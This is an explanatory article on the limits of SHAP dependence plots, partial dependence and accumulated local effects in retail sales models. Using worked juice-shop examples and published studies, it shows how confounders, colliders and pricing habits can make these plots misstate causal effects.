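Partial dependence plots and individual curves can use unrealistic rows, as marginal SHAP values can. If the shop offers deep discounts only on holidays, setting every row to half price produces forecasts for ordinary days at half price, even though the shop has never had such a day.

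Accumulated local effects plots avoid most of these combinations. The program divides the feature's range into small intervals. Within each interval, it takes only the rows whose values are there, moves them from one end of the interval to the other, and averages the changes in the forecast. Adding up the averages from left to right gives the curve:

ALE(x) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂z | feature = z ] dz − C

The integral runs from the feature's lowest value to x, and the constant C makes the curve average zero. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends this method as a robust alternative when features are correlated.

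The three-day example from the discussion of dropping features shows how far the displays can differ. In it, a third of the days are holidays, all at half price. The model forecasts 90 and 110 cartons for ordinary days at full price and at 20% off, and 250 and 150 for holidays at those prices, which never happen. Each display gives a different account of the step from full price to 20% off:

| Display | Change from full price to 20% off |
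|---|---|
| Individual curve for an ordinary day | +20 |
| Accumulated local effects | +20 |
| SHAP dependence plot (marginal values) | 0 |
| Partial dependence | −20 |

The partial dependence curve falls by 20 because a third of the rows it averages are impossible holidays, for which the forecast drops by 100. On ordinary days, the forecast rises by 20. The dependence plot is flat because it is halfway between that fall and that rise. Accumulated local effects use only the ordinary days here and give the correct direction.

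They work less well for the next step, from 20% off to half price. No day has a discount in between, so the program has to change either an ordinary day's discount to half price or a holiday's to 20% off. Small intervals help only if the data contain rows close to both ends of each interval.

Accumulated local effects are also averages, so like partial dependence, they can hide opposite responses. Each part of the curve uses only the rows with feature values in that range, so the left side may describe ordinary weeks and the right side Christmas. The whole curve may then not match the model's response on any one day.

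Accumulated local effects are usually the safest of these summaries when features are strongly correlated. Individual curves are better when features interact strongly, preferably drawn only over discounts that the shop has used on similar days. If both problems occur, an analyst can split the rows into groups, such as weekends and weekdays, and draw accumulated local effects for each. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) also mentions conditional partial dependence, which averages over rows that are realistic for each value.

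SHAP dependence plots are convenient for a first look because an analyst can draw them from the SHAP values already computed for the importance ranking. Running the model again with different discounts is a better way to find out how the forecast for a particular Saturday changes with the discount.

### Separating out the interactions

SHAP interaction values split each SHAP value into a main effect and a share of every interaction between two features. The value for features i and j is the change in i's SHAP value when j is present instead of absent, divided equally between them. The main effect is what remains:

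main effect of i = φᵢ − Σ φᵢⱼ

For the original juice model, the discount's main effect is 15 cartons on every day with a discount and −15 on every day without one. Its share of the interaction with the weekend is 2.5 or −2.5 cartons. A plot of main effects leaves out this share, so it has no vertical spread within either group of days. It rises by 30 cartons between the groups, the same as the partial dependence plot.

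Lundberg and colleagues drew these plots for blood pressure. The main effects had very little vertical spread, and the interaction with age accounted for most of the spread in the original plot. The two plots together made the interaction easier to see than colour alone did.

Computing time grows with the number of features because the program repeats the TreeSHAP calculation for each one, as Lundberg and colleagues explain in the 2019 paper. A model with 42 features has 861 pairs of features, so an analyst needs a way to choose which pairs to plot. Interactions among three or more features have no separate plots because the method splits them among the pairs and main effects.

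### Delivery times, discounts and prices at JD.com

*A Hybrid Statistical-Machine Learning Approach for Analysing Online Customer Behavior* (Alizamir, Bandara and colleagues, 2022) presents dependence plots for a model of purchases at JD.com, China's largest online retailer. The data covered one product category in March 2018 and included 454,897 buyers, about 95% of whom ordered a single unit. The features described the customer, the product, the list price, the promised delivery time and several kinds of discount.

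A LightGBM model predicted how much each customer would buy. Its root mean squared error was 0.94, compared with 1.01 for a nearest-neighbour method and 1.13 and 1.15 for two kinds of linear regression. Promised delivery time ranked first by SHAP importance, followed by direct discounts, quantity discounts, list price and coupons.

The plot for delivery time generally rises as the promised wait grows from one day. Colouring the dots by the customer's level, which reflects past spending, showed that the highest SHAP values belonged mostly to customers who had bought a lot before. Alizamir and colleagues suggest that customers stock up when delivery is slow, and recommend faster delivery to discourage these bulk orders.

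The plots support the claim that the model tends to predict larger orders when the promised wait is longer, especially for high-level customers. It is less certain how much a particular customer's prediction would change, because the colours indicate an interaction and part of the change may be in the SHAP value for customer level. An individual curve for that customer would show the full change.

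The plots for direct and quantity discounts show mostly positive SHAP values, even for small discounts. Alizamir and colleagues conclude that "a little direct discount goes a long way". Supporting that conclusion requires comparing small discounts with no discount, by looking at the step up from the dots at zero discount. A positive value alone shows only that the discount moves the model's prediction for that order up from the baseline. Quantity discounts are harder to interpret because customers normally get them by ordering several units, so the model may be using the discount as a sign of a large order.

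The SHAP value for list price turns negative near 200 RMB. Alizamir and colleagues advise that prices above this level "hinder sales" unless the seller offers discounts, and describe 200 RMB as a possible anchor point for customers. But any downward-sloping plot crosses zero somewhere, at a point that depends on the background data. If the background contained only expensive products, the same model's plot would probably cross zero at a higher price. A sharp drop near 200 RMB would be better evidence that this price is special in the model.

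The size of the SHAP values is also hard to interpret. The model's average prediction was about 0.48, although every buyer ordered at least one unit. The model may predict a transformed quantity, such as a logarithm, in which case the heights of the dots do not measure units ordered.

Alizamir and colleagues say in a footnote to their importance ranking that the word "impact" does not imply causality. But their recommendations assume that changing delivery times and discounts would change what customers buy, and the plots cannot show whether it would.

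### When one price appears in several columns

*Automobile demand forecasting* (2025), a more recent study of car sales, shows another difficulty with plotting one feature at a time. Price features ranked low in its overall SHAP analysis but could strongly affect individual forecasts. The model had one column for a car's price and another for its price relative to similar cars. A lower price raised predicted demand, but a low relative price could reduce it. The study suggests that buyers of premium cars may take an unusually low price as a sign of poor quality.

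The evidence is a waterfall plot, which shows the SHAP values for a single forecast, here for one type of car in one market. It shows whether each feature raised or lowered that forecast, but not how the feature's contribution changes with its value. Dependence plots of the two price columns would show whether the same pattern holds for other cars and markets.

Even those plots would not directly show how the forecast responds to a price cut, because a cut lowers both columns at once, and one SHAP value might rise while the other falls. The same problem arises in a supermarket's table that lists the price, the percentage discount and the price relative to last month. To find the model's response, an analyst has to change all the affected columns together, run the model again and compare the forecasts.

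## Why a feature's role in the model can differ from its effect on sales

An analyst can run a sales model at several discounts to see exactly how its forecasts change. Even if the model forecasts held-out days accurately, those changes can be too large, too small or in the wrong direction compared with how shoppers would respond.

### Demand that the table does not record

Suppose daily juice sales follow this rule:

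sales = 100 + 30Q + 10D

Here D is 1 on discount days, and Q is 1 on days when demand is high, perhaps because of an event near the shop. The discount adds 10 cartons on any day. Demand is high on half the days. The manager knows from experience which days will be slow and uses discounts mainly to raise sales on those days, so discounts run on 80% of low-demand days and 20% of high-demand days. The sales table has no column for Q.

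| Kind of day | Share of days | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Low demand, full price | 10% | 100 |
| Low demand, discount | 40% | 110 |
| High demand, full price | 40% | 130 |
| High demand, discount | 10% | 140 |

Sales average 116 cartons on discount days and 124 on full-price days, so a model that has only the discount column predicts those two numbers. Its baseline is 120, so the discount's SHAP value is −4 on discount days and 4 on full-price days. The dependence plot therefore falls by 8 cartons, even though the discount adds 10 cartons to sales. The gap of 18 comes from demand, which the model has no column for. High demand adds 30 cartons and occurs on 20% of discount days and 80% of full-price days. That 60-point difference lowers average sales on discount days by 18 cartons relative to full-price days. Marginal and conditional SHAP values are identical here because the model has only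 one feature, so switching between them would not help.

If the table had a column for Q, the model could compare discount days with full-price days at the same level of demand. Sales rise from 100 to 110 on low-demand days and from 130 to 140 on high-demand days. The model would learn the rule exactly, and the plot would rise by 10.

The direction of the error depends on when the manager runs discounts. If discounts ran on 80% of high-demand days and 20% of low-demand days, the averages would be 134 cartons with a discount and 106 without. The plot would then rise by 28 cartons, almost three times the discount's effect. Merchants who plan promotions for weeks they expect to be strong, as Iyer describes, would cause the plot to overstate the effect in this way.

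Hong and colleagues give a formula for the error when the feature is a price. They assume that the logarithm of sales changes by β for each unit of the logarithm of price, and that hidden demand ξ also raises sales. The retailer lowers the log price by δ for each unit of hidden demand. A model fitted to the resulting data learns this slope:

β − δ × Var(ξ) / Var(log price)

Suppose β is −2, δ is 0.3, the variance of hidden demand is 0.25 and the variance of log price is 0.075. The learned slope is then −3. A 10% price rise would reduce sales by about 17%, but the model would predict a fall of about 25%.

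### An advert that works through visitors

Suppose an advert raises the number of daily visitors to a shop from 50 to 60, and each visitor buys two units. The advert's effect is 20 units a day. If the table records both adverts and visitors, a model can forecast sales perfectly as twice the number of visitors. This model doesn't use the advert column, so the advert's marginal SHAP value is 0 every day. A manager who cancelled the advert because of this would sell 20 fewer units a day.

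Conditional SHAP values give the advert some credit, but not the right amount. If only the advert changes the number of visitors, these values split the credit equally between the advert and visitor columns, as they did with the weekend and the adverts. The advert's plot then rises by 10 units, which is half of the advert's effect.

The marginal value is correct, but only as a measure of what the advert adds if the number of visitors stays the same. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) shows that partial dependence plots have the same limitation. They display the natural direct effect, which is the effect of changing one feature while the others keep the values they had before the change. Here the direct effect is 0, but someone deciding whether to pay for the advert needs the total effect, which is 20.

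If the analyst removes the visitor column, the model predicts 100 units without the advert and 120 with it, and the plot rises by the full 20. In a real shop, though, visitor numbers also vary for reasons unrelated to adverts, so removing the column would make forecasts less accurate. An analyst who chooses columns by held-out error would therefore keep it. Columns for website visits, or for the extra shelf space a shop gives to promoted products, can play the same role.

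### The visitor count as a collider

Hiding part of an effect is not the worst that a visitor column can do. Suppose the shop tosses a coin each day to decide whether to run an advert, A. Street festivals, E, take place on half the days, independently of the adverts, and the table does not record them. Each brings a hundred extra visitors, so the number of extra visitors in hundreds is V = A + E. Sales are

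sales = 100 + 10V + 20E

The last term is there because festival-goers are thirsty. An advert brings one hundred visitors and therefore adds 10 cartons.

| Advert | Festival | Extra visitors (hundreds) | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 100 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 110 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 130 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 140 |

Among days with one hundred extra visitors, those with an advert sell 110 cartons and those without sell 130. If the extra visitors did not come because of an advert, they must have come because of a festival, and festivals sell more juice. A model with both columns can use this to fit every day exactly:

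f = 100 + 30V − 20A

The advert's marginal SHAP value is −10 on advert days and 10 on other days, so its dependence plot falls by 20 cartons when there is an advert. Without the visitor column, the model would predict 125 cartons with an advert and 115 without, and the difference of 10 cartons is the advert's correct effect. But the model's forecasts would typically miss by 15 cartons. Adding the column makes the forecasts perfect but gives the advert's contribution the wrong sign, even though the shop randomised its adverts.

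The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this phenomenon explaining away. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, demonstrate it in Shapley values with a simulated diabetes test. Some patients eat breakfast before the test, and their blood glucose follows

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × grams of carbohydrate + 40 if diabetic + noise

Breakfast has no connection with diabetes in the simulation, yet eating more carbohydrate gets negative Shapley values, as if it made diabetes less likely. This happens because a glucose reading of 125 is expected in a healthy person who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate but suggests diabetes in someone who ate nothing. Information about breakfast therefore improves the diagnosis, even though a large breakfast does not protect against the disease.

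Ordinary regression has the same problem. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics-education researchers, gives an example in which adding a collider to the regression changes a coefficient from the correct 0.20 to −0.19. Econometricians call such a variable a bad control. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2024) describes how to use causal graphs to understand and resolve the problem.

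### Columns that stand in for the causes

A model can also give credit to a feature with no effect when the real causes are in the table. Suppose holidays and product launches each add 10 cartons to a week's sales. The marketing team spends one unit of money on adverts for each holiday and each launch, and the adverts have no effect. Two models then make identical forecasts:

- f = 100 + 10 × holiday + 10 × launch
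- f = 100 + 10 × advertising spend

Most fitting programs choose between such models by regularisation, which penalises complicated models so that they learn less noise. The lasso, for example, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. That sum is 20 for the model with the real causes and 10 for the model with advertising, so the lasso selects the advertising model. Limiting the size of a decision tree also favours advertising, because the tree can separate the three levels of sales with two tests on advertising spend but would need three tests on holidays and launches.

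In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, part of SHAP's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues give this explanation for a misleading advertising plot in their simulated subscription business. They point out that the preference for simple models is useful for forecasting and is a problem only when someone uses the model to decide what to change.

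In practice, advertising would not follow holidays and launches perfectly, and the exceptions would give the model some chance to find the real causes. But a thousand rows may contain only a few exceptions, and the penalty can outweigh the small gain in accuracy from fitting them.

In *The challenges and dangers of causally interpreting machine learning models*, Greenwell and Schappler, data scientists at the retail analytics company 84.51°, trained XGBoost on 10,000 simulated rows with four features. The feature with the highest SHAP importance had a positive effect on the outcome, but its dependence plot sloped downward because the model lacked a confounder. The second-ranked feature had an upward-sloping plot but no effect on the outcome; it was correlated with the outcome because another feature influenced both. Greenwell and Schappler designed the data to produce these errors, so the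 simulation does not show how common such errors are.

Gupta and Surendran found signs of a similar problem in a retailer's real data from 2019 to 2024. Their SHAP plot for negative customer perception sloped slightly upwards, as if unhappy customers bought more. This feature overlapped with another that measured how unresponsive sellers were. To estimate the effect of unresponsiveness, they used double machine learning, which first removes the parts of the feature and of sales that chosen confounders predict. The estimated effect was positive when they controlled only for customer perception, but negative when they also controlled for underperforming products and out-of-stock items.

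They call the negative sign correct because slow replies should reduce sales, which is plausible, but they had no experiment to confirm it. Slow replies may also worsen customer perception. Perception would then be a mediator, and including it in the model would hide part of the effect. The change of sign is still good evidence that the estimated effect depends heavily on which columns the analyst includes.

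### Past sales and earlier prices

Last week's or yesterday's sales are often the most important feature in a sales model, and they contain the effects of earlier decisions. Suppose some customers return the day after buying, so that

sales today = 50 + 0.5 × sales yesterday + 10 × price cut today

At full price the shop sells 100 cartons a day. If it cuts the price permanently, sales rise to 110 on the first day, 115 on the second and 117.5 on the third, and eventually settle at 120, a lasting gain of 20 cartons a day. A model that learns this pattern exactly has a price-cut plot that rises by only 10 cartons, because the rest of the effect reaches the forecast through yesterday's sales. The plot correctly shows how a one-day price cut affects that day's sales, but it shows only half the lasting daily effect of a permanent cut.

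*Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning* (2020) calls a related problem in retail forecasting "temporal confounding". It warns that a model relying on such patterns hides the actual causal relationships and generalises less well.

A model trained on past prices can even predict that raising a price will increase sales. Crasson, Nabet and Lécuyer (2024), in *Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series*, trained a LightGBM model and a neural network to predict daily ticket sales for passenger trains. Both forecast well. But when the researchers raised one train's prices by 30% throughout, both models predicted that more people would buy tickets. In 13% of cases across the test data, LightGBM predicted that demand would rise after a move to the next higher price. The neural network did so in 28% of cases.

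The railway's staff set high prices when they expect a train to be popular, so a history of high prices is a sign of strong demand in the training data. The models apply this pattern even when the researchers enter the high prices themselves. Crasson and colleagues attribute the reversed predictions to past prices and past demand.

However, dropping past sales altogether could make the estimated effect less accurate. If high demand lasts for several weeks, recent sales partly reflect the hidden Q in the juice example, so including them reduces the confounding between today's discount and today's sales. The same column can contain both useful information about demand and part of the effect the manager wants to measure.

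### Stock and stock-outs

Stock predicts sales partly because managers order more when they expect to sell more. Suppose demand is 100 cartons on ordinary days and 140 on busy ones, and the manager always stocks 20 more than demand. Stock is then 120 or 160, and a model can predict sales perfectly as stock minus 20. The SHAP dependence plot for stock rises by 40 cartons between the two stock levels, but if the shop stocked 160 cartons on an ordinary day, it would still sell 100.

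Stock does limit sales when there is too little of it. If the shop had only 80 cartons on an ordinary day, it would sell only 80. The records contain no such day, so what the model has learned about stock comes only from the manager's ordering habits.

Gupta and Surendran found that the SHAP values for inventory rose at first, then fell at very high inventory levels. They suggest that too much inventory may cause other problems that reduce sales. But inventory may instead build up because sales are weak. The plot would look the same in either case, but only the first explanation gives the retailer a reason to hold less stock.

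When an item sells out, recorded sales show only the minimum demand, as *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) points out. *Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a forecasting system for medicines, notes that an inventory field alone is not enough to determine how many sales a pharmacy lost.

Suppose a discount raises demand for juice from 100 cartons to 150, but the shop has only 120, so recorded sales rise by 20. That is the correct effect for a manager who will order 120 cartons again, but with a larger delivery the discount could raise sales by up to 50. A model trained on these records would show a rise of 20 in either case.

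This error can be larger for some features than for others because stock-outs do not happen at random. Wang and colleagues found that stock-outs were more frequent with deeper discounts and, on borderline statistical evidence, with rain. Higher temperatures went with more stock-outs of frozen goods and fewer of meat, poultry and eggs. A dependence plot for temperature could therefore understate how much hot weather raises demand for frozen goods but be more accurate for other products.

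### When a causal reading holds

Under certain conditions, a plot of a predictive model does show a causal effect. Zhao and Hastie begin *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2021) by observing that the formula for partial dependence is the same as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment formula. Writing x for the feature of interest and C for the other features, Pearl's formula is

E[sales | do(x)] = average over C of E[sales | x, C]

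A partial dependence plot computes the right-hand side, with the model's forecast in place of E[sales | x, C]. The two sides are equal if C satisfies Pearl's back-door criterion, which has two parts:

- C contains nothing that the feature influences, directly or through other variables.
- C blocks every back-door path, meaning every path in the causal graph that connects the feature to sales and begins with an arrow pointing into the feature.

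A path follows arrows in the graph, in either direction. C blocks a path if it includes a variable on the path that is not a collider. A path that contains a collider is already blocked, as long as C includes neither the collider nor anything it influences.

In the hidden-demand example, the back-door path runs from the discount through Q to sales. A model without Q leaves this path open. With Q included, the partial dependence is 125 with a discount (the average of 110 and 140) and 115 without (the average of 100 and 130). The difference of 10 is the causal effect. The two visitor examples fail the other part of the criterion, because the advert influences the number of visitors.

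A column that the feature influences can still be useful to someone who wants the feature's direct effect. Zhao and Hastie illustrate this with house prices in Boston. Houses were more expensive in districts farther from the employment centres. But individual curves from a random forest, which hold a district's other attributes fixed, showed predicted prices falling with distance, especially close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people will pay more to live near the centres when districts are otherwise alike, but that central districts have disadvantages such as more crime. The curves show a direct effect only if the other features block the back-door paths, which Zhao and Hastie had to assume.

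The criterion applies to one feature at a time. In the juice model that includes Q, the discount's plot shows its total effect, but the plot for Q does not. High demand directly adds 30 cartons. It also makes the manager discount less often, on 20% of days instead of 80%, which lowers sales by 6 cartons. The total effect of high demand is therefore 24 cartons, but the plot for Q shows the direct effect of 30. An importance ranking puts both features on one scale, although the discount's bar is based on a total effect and Q's bar on a direct effect.

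A further condition for SHAP dependence plots is that the feature must not interact with other features in the model. If it does, a plot of marginal SHAP values may have a different shape from the partial dependence plot, and its steps may not match the feature's effect on sales.

The model must also fit well. Suppose regularisation shrinks the model's response to Q from 30 cartons to 20. The missing 10 cartons act like hidden demand, and the model's response to the discount falls by 60% of them, from 10 cartons to 4. Crasson and colleagues explain that this kind of bias occurs with limited data even when the table contains every confounder. Comparing several models can reveal some of the uncertainty. For example, Zhao and Hastie used three tree-based methods to estimate how a car's acceleration affects its fuel economy, and the methods produced different trends.

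The data must cover the values that the manager wants to compare. If discounts ran on every low-demand day and no high-demand day, discount days would sell 110 cartons and the others 130. The rule with effects of 30 for demand and 10 for the discount would fit these sales perfectly, but so would a rule with effects of 20 for demand and 0 for the discount. Recording Q would not help, because the data contain no two days with the same demand and different prices.

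Retail prices often vary too little to show how price affects sales. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* describes long periods of stable prices as a basic difficulty in estimating price effects. PepsiCo's model therefore shares information across brands, package sizes, flavours and retailers. It also penalises any estimate in which a higher price raises sales, so the direction of the estimated effect is partly assumed. Crasson and colleagues had the same problem with train tickets. Their data contain only small departures from each train's typical price, and they describe the lack of evidence about other prices as a fundamental limit of any causal method.

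All these conditions are easier to meet when the feature varies independently of everything else that affects sales. If the manager in the first example had decided on discounts by tossing a coin, the plot would correctly rise by 10 even if the model left out Q. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is uncommon in ordinary business data but easy to find in data that include experiments. The model must still leave out columns that the discount influences, as the collider example shows.

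### Why accuracy and more rows do not remove the error

It is tempting to think that a sufficiently accurate model must have learned the true effect. In the hidden-demand example, however, the true effect would make the forecasts worse. These are the typical errors, measured as root mean squared error, of three models that lack Q:

| Model without Q | Forecast with discount | Forecast at full price | Typical error |
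|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the data | 116 | 124 | 12.0 |
| Ignores the discount | 120 | 120 | 12.6 |
| Uses the true effect of 10 | 125 | 115 | 15.0 |

Discount days are mostly slow days. If a model's inputs don't identify the slow days, any procedure that minimises forecast error will make it predict lower sales when there is a discount, even though discounts raise sales.

Leaving out a confounder may also barely reduce a model's accuracy, so a high score doesn't rule out biased estimates. Scikit-learn's *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects* simulates 10,000 workers whose wages depend on ability, a college degree, experience and their parents' wages. Ability also makes a degree more likely. A linear regression with all four features recovers the true effects and has an R² of 0.975. Without ability, the regression overstates the effect of a degree, but its R² is still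 0.968.

Collecting more days under the same pricing habits makes the estimate more precise but does not move it towards the correct value of 10. Suppose other influences on juice sales give days with the same price a standard deviation of 20 cartons. With 100 discount days and 100 full-price days, the 95% range for the estimated difference is about −8 ± 5.5. With 10,000 of each, it is −8 ± 0.55. The formula from Hong and colleagues does not include the number of rows, so adding rows would not change its result either.

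Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated sales of facial tissues in 731 stores, so they knew the true response to price. In one version of the data, discounts were deeper when hidden demand was high. In that version, forecast errors generally fell as the training data grew from 100 store-weeks to as many as 102,340, but the error in the predicted response to a 10% price change stayed flat or rose for all the forecasting models. When prices did not depend on hidden demand, more data generally reduced both errors.

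With all the data, LightGBM's forecast error was similar in the two versions, at 33.5% with confounding and 34.8% without. Its error in the price response was 9.2% with confounding and 6.6% without. An analyst who compared only the forecast errors could not have known that the price response was less accurate with confounding.

Adding a relevant column can also improve a model's sales forecast while making its estimate of the price response worse. Hong and colleagues gave the models two columns that influenced prices but had no connection with hidden demand, one of them the product's cost to the chain. LightGBM's forecast error fell to 30.6%, but its error in the price response rose to 15.3%, higher than the 14.4% error from predicting that price changes have no effect. This is probably because prices vary less among weeks with the same cost, and a larger share of the remaining variation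 comes from hidden demand. The denominator in the formula for the learned slope therefore shrinks, and the error grows. Economists use such columns to estimate price effects, but in a different way.

### When the pricing policy changes

A sales model's accuracy is only dependable while managers keep their old pricing habits. Suppose the manager in the juice example sees the falling dependence plot and decides to change the discounts:

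| New policy | Model's forecast | Actual average sales |
|---|---|---|
| Never discount | 124 | 115 |
| Discount every day | 116 | 125 |

Under the old policy, the shop sold an average of 120 cartons a day. The manager who stops discounting expects to gain 4 cartons a day but loses 5. The model without Q was accurate while discounts signaled slow days, and the new policy removes that connection. A model that included Q and had learned the true rule would forecast correctly under either policy.

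Zhao and Hastie recount a medical example in which a model trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without it. The hospital's policy was to send patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed intensive care, they might have withheld the treatment that was keeping these patients alive.

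Testing a model only under the old pricing policy will not reveal this weakness. *Causal Forecasting for Pricing* (2023) tested a model designed to estimate how price affects demand at an online retailer. The model was about as accurate as leading forecasting models when prices followed the same policy as in training, but clearly better when the test period included pricing policies absent from the training data.

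Retraining the model after a policy change restores the accuracy of its forecasts, but the plot may still be wrong. If the manager began to discount on 80% of high-demand days and 20% of low-demand days, the plot for a model retrained on the new records would rise by 28 cartons instead of falling by 8. Shoppers would still buy only 10 more cartons because of the discount.

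## How often SHAP output is read causally, and how it compares with known effects

Researchers often present SHAP charts as evidence about customers. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers, mostly in business research, that relied on SHAP or on LIME, an older method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. SHAP appeared in 94% of them. In 42.5% of the 181 papers, the researchers used an explanation of a model's predictions to draw conclusions about the actual outcome.

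### Claims in published research

The practice was less common in leading business journals, appearing in 9 of 56 papers (16.1%), compared with 68 of the other 125 (54%).

One study took SHAP values to show which smartphone features customers prefer. Another used them to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and based advice to managers on the result. Alizamir and colleagues' recommendations to JD.com, described earlier, also rest on a causal reading of SHAP values.

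One typical claim of this kind, according to Wang and colleagues, is that managers should choose features with a positive mean SHAP value because these have positive effects on the outcome. This is wrong even as a description of the model. In the juice example, a discount raises the model's forecast on every kind of day, but the discount's mean SHAP value is zero.

The count depends on judgement, because human coders and a language model classified each paper and the researchers then settled the disagreements. Some of the wording they object to is ambiguous. For example, one claim they present as typical is about the importance of features "in predicting" the outcome, which could describe only the model. An earlier version of the review, covering 150 papers, classed 42% as clear cases and another 15% as ambiguous.

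Academic papers are also an imperfect guide to what retail analysts do, but some evidence suggests that practitioners misread the charts too. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and another explanation tool, and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts displayed. The study looked at misreading in general, so it did not measure how often people read the charts causally.

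### Relationships in the data and causal effects

The review does not give such a rate either, because a claim about the data need not be causal. In the hidden-demand example, an analyst can correctly report that the shop sells less on discount days, but would be wrong to advise the manager to stop discounting, because each discount adds 10 cartons.

Wang and colleagues' figure of 42.5% includes both statements that assume a feature has an effect and statements that do not. One paper in their review suggests that customers with high values of certain features are more likely to leave, which could be true even if the features had no effect. The advice to hotel managers does assume an effect. The share of papers that read SHAP output causally is therefore probably lower than 42.5%, but the review does not show by how much.

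Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study that used SHAP to find features that might matter for restaurant survival, then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method designed to estimate causal effects. Oh and Jin make a similar argument about scientific models in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation can together suggest hypotheses, but cannot justify a claim about the phenomenon without outside evidence.

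### Three misreadings and a checklist

Sarpong and Commey list three statements that have appeared in published papers:

- A feature caused the prediction.
- Increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's SHAP value.
- One feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon.

In their view, no standard attribution method supports any of these statements without strong extra assumptions. Some of the statements are more defensible than others, though. A program's inputs influence its output, and Janzing and colleagues defend marginal SHAP values as a measure of that influence. It is therefore fairly reasonable to say that the discount helped cause a high forecast, as long as the speaker also names the background data.

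The statement about one unit is usually false even for the model, as the discounted weekend showed. An analyst can find this mistake by rerunning the model. The statement about the underlying phenomenon concerns shoppers, so an analyst can't check it using the model alone.

To make attributions easier to interpret, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things that a study should report:

| Part of the study | What to report |
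|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output it explains; what counts as a feature, and how the chart groups or transforms the values; the background data |
| The method | How it fills in missing features; how it samples coalitions; which axioms it satisfies; the approximation error and random seeds |
| The evidence | Whether the explanation changes when someone randomises the model or the data; a measure of faithfulness or stability; known ways the method can fail in this setting |

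For a sales model, these items would show whether SHAP values are in cartons or logarithms, and whether the analyst combined the product columns before or after taking absolute values. They might not prevent a causal misreading. Sarpong and Commey count causal misinterpretation among the known failures, which the last item covers, but no item requires a causal graph or a list of possible confounders. Their example of a completed checklist, for a credit risk model, includes a warning about two correlated features but does not mention causation. A retailer could complete a checklist in the same way and still use a dependence plot to justify a price cut. Sarpong and Commey offer the list as a proposal, and other researchers have yet to adopt it as a standard.

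### A test with every cause in the table

The true effects of features are rarely known in real data, so Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets from formulas they had chosen. The datasets covered every combination of three settings for each of four properties: the number of features, the strength of the correlations, the number of nonlinear terms and the number of interaction terms. Each dataset had 5,000 rows. The researchers trained several kinds of model, including XGBoost, LightGBM and neural networks, on 80% of the rows and kept the one that performed best in validation.

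Their direction score tests whether SHAP values rise and fall with the outcome. For one row x, they change feature j by an amount δ and compute two differences:

change in SHAP value = φⱼ(x with xⱼ + δ) − φⱼ(x)

change in outcome = G(x with xⱼ + δ) − G(x)

Here G is the formula that generated the outcome. The row passes if both differences have the same sign. If the outcome barely changes, the SHAP value must also barely change. The direction score is the share of tests passed across many rows and values of δ, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

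The strength score compares two importance rankings, one from the SHAP values of the fitted model and one from the SHAP values of the true formula. It is the rank correlation between them:

strength score = 1 − 6 × Σ(difference in rank)² / [d(d² − 1)]

where d is the number of features. Identical rankings score 1. With five features, the score falls to 0.5 if the first and third features trade places and so do the fourth and fifth.

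SHAP scored well on average for both strength and direction. Its worst scores were for strength, which fell to about 0.5 on some datasets, while direction scores did not fall as low. The importance ranking was therefore less dependable than the direction of effects, at least in the worst cases. Correlation between features lowered the scores more than any other property of the data, which is a concern for sales tables with many overlapping prices and averages.

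The direction score is a fairer test than the one in the paper's earlier version, which compared the sign of a SHAP value with the slope of the true relationship. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value changes sign at the feature's average, so its sign disagrees with the slope's for about half of the rows, even though a dependence plot would show the correct slope.

The revised score can still penalise a perfect model. Suppose a discount adds 70 cartons at weekends and takes off 10 on weekdays, as in the earlier formula, and the model has learned this exactly. On weekdays, the discount lowers sales by 10 but its SHAP value rises by 10, so every weekday row fails the test. If half the rows were weekdays, the discount would score 0.5. Some of the errors that Wang and colleagues found may therefore come from the way SHAP divides interactions, but probably only a small share, because interactions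 had little practical effect on the scores.

The strength score is also limited because the true ranking it uses is a SHAP ranking, which depends on how much each feature varied. In the earlier example of a shop that hardly changed its price, temperature ranks above price even if the model is exactly right. A perfect strength score would mean only that the fitted model reproduces that order.

### Accuracy and agreement between models

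Wang and colleagues also trained several models on each dataset, with accuracy (the share of rows classified correctly) ranging from 70% to 90%. SHAP's direction score rose by an average of 0.104 with each 5-percentage-point increase in accuracy, or about 0.31 from the lowest accuracy band to the highest.

They conclude that high accuracy is necessary for reliable explanations but not sufficient. This makes sense when the table contains every cause of the outcome, as it did in their simulations, because a model can then improve only by getting closer to the true formula. If a cause is missing, high accuracy is not necessary for a correct causal reading. In the hidden-demand example, the model with the true discount effect forecast less accurately than the model that got the effect's sign wrong.

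Similarly accurate models can also rank features differently. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues compared the feature rankings of the ten best models, whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of each other. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and 11th in another.

Such disagreement can serve as a warning. Across the datasets, agreement between the models' SHAP rankings correlated at 0.79 with the strength score, but at only 0.33 with the direction score. If several good models produce similar rankings, an analyst therefore has a reason to trust the ranking, but much less reason to trust the slopes. Comparing the models' predictions instead would help little, because agreement between predictions correlated at only 0.09 with the strength score.

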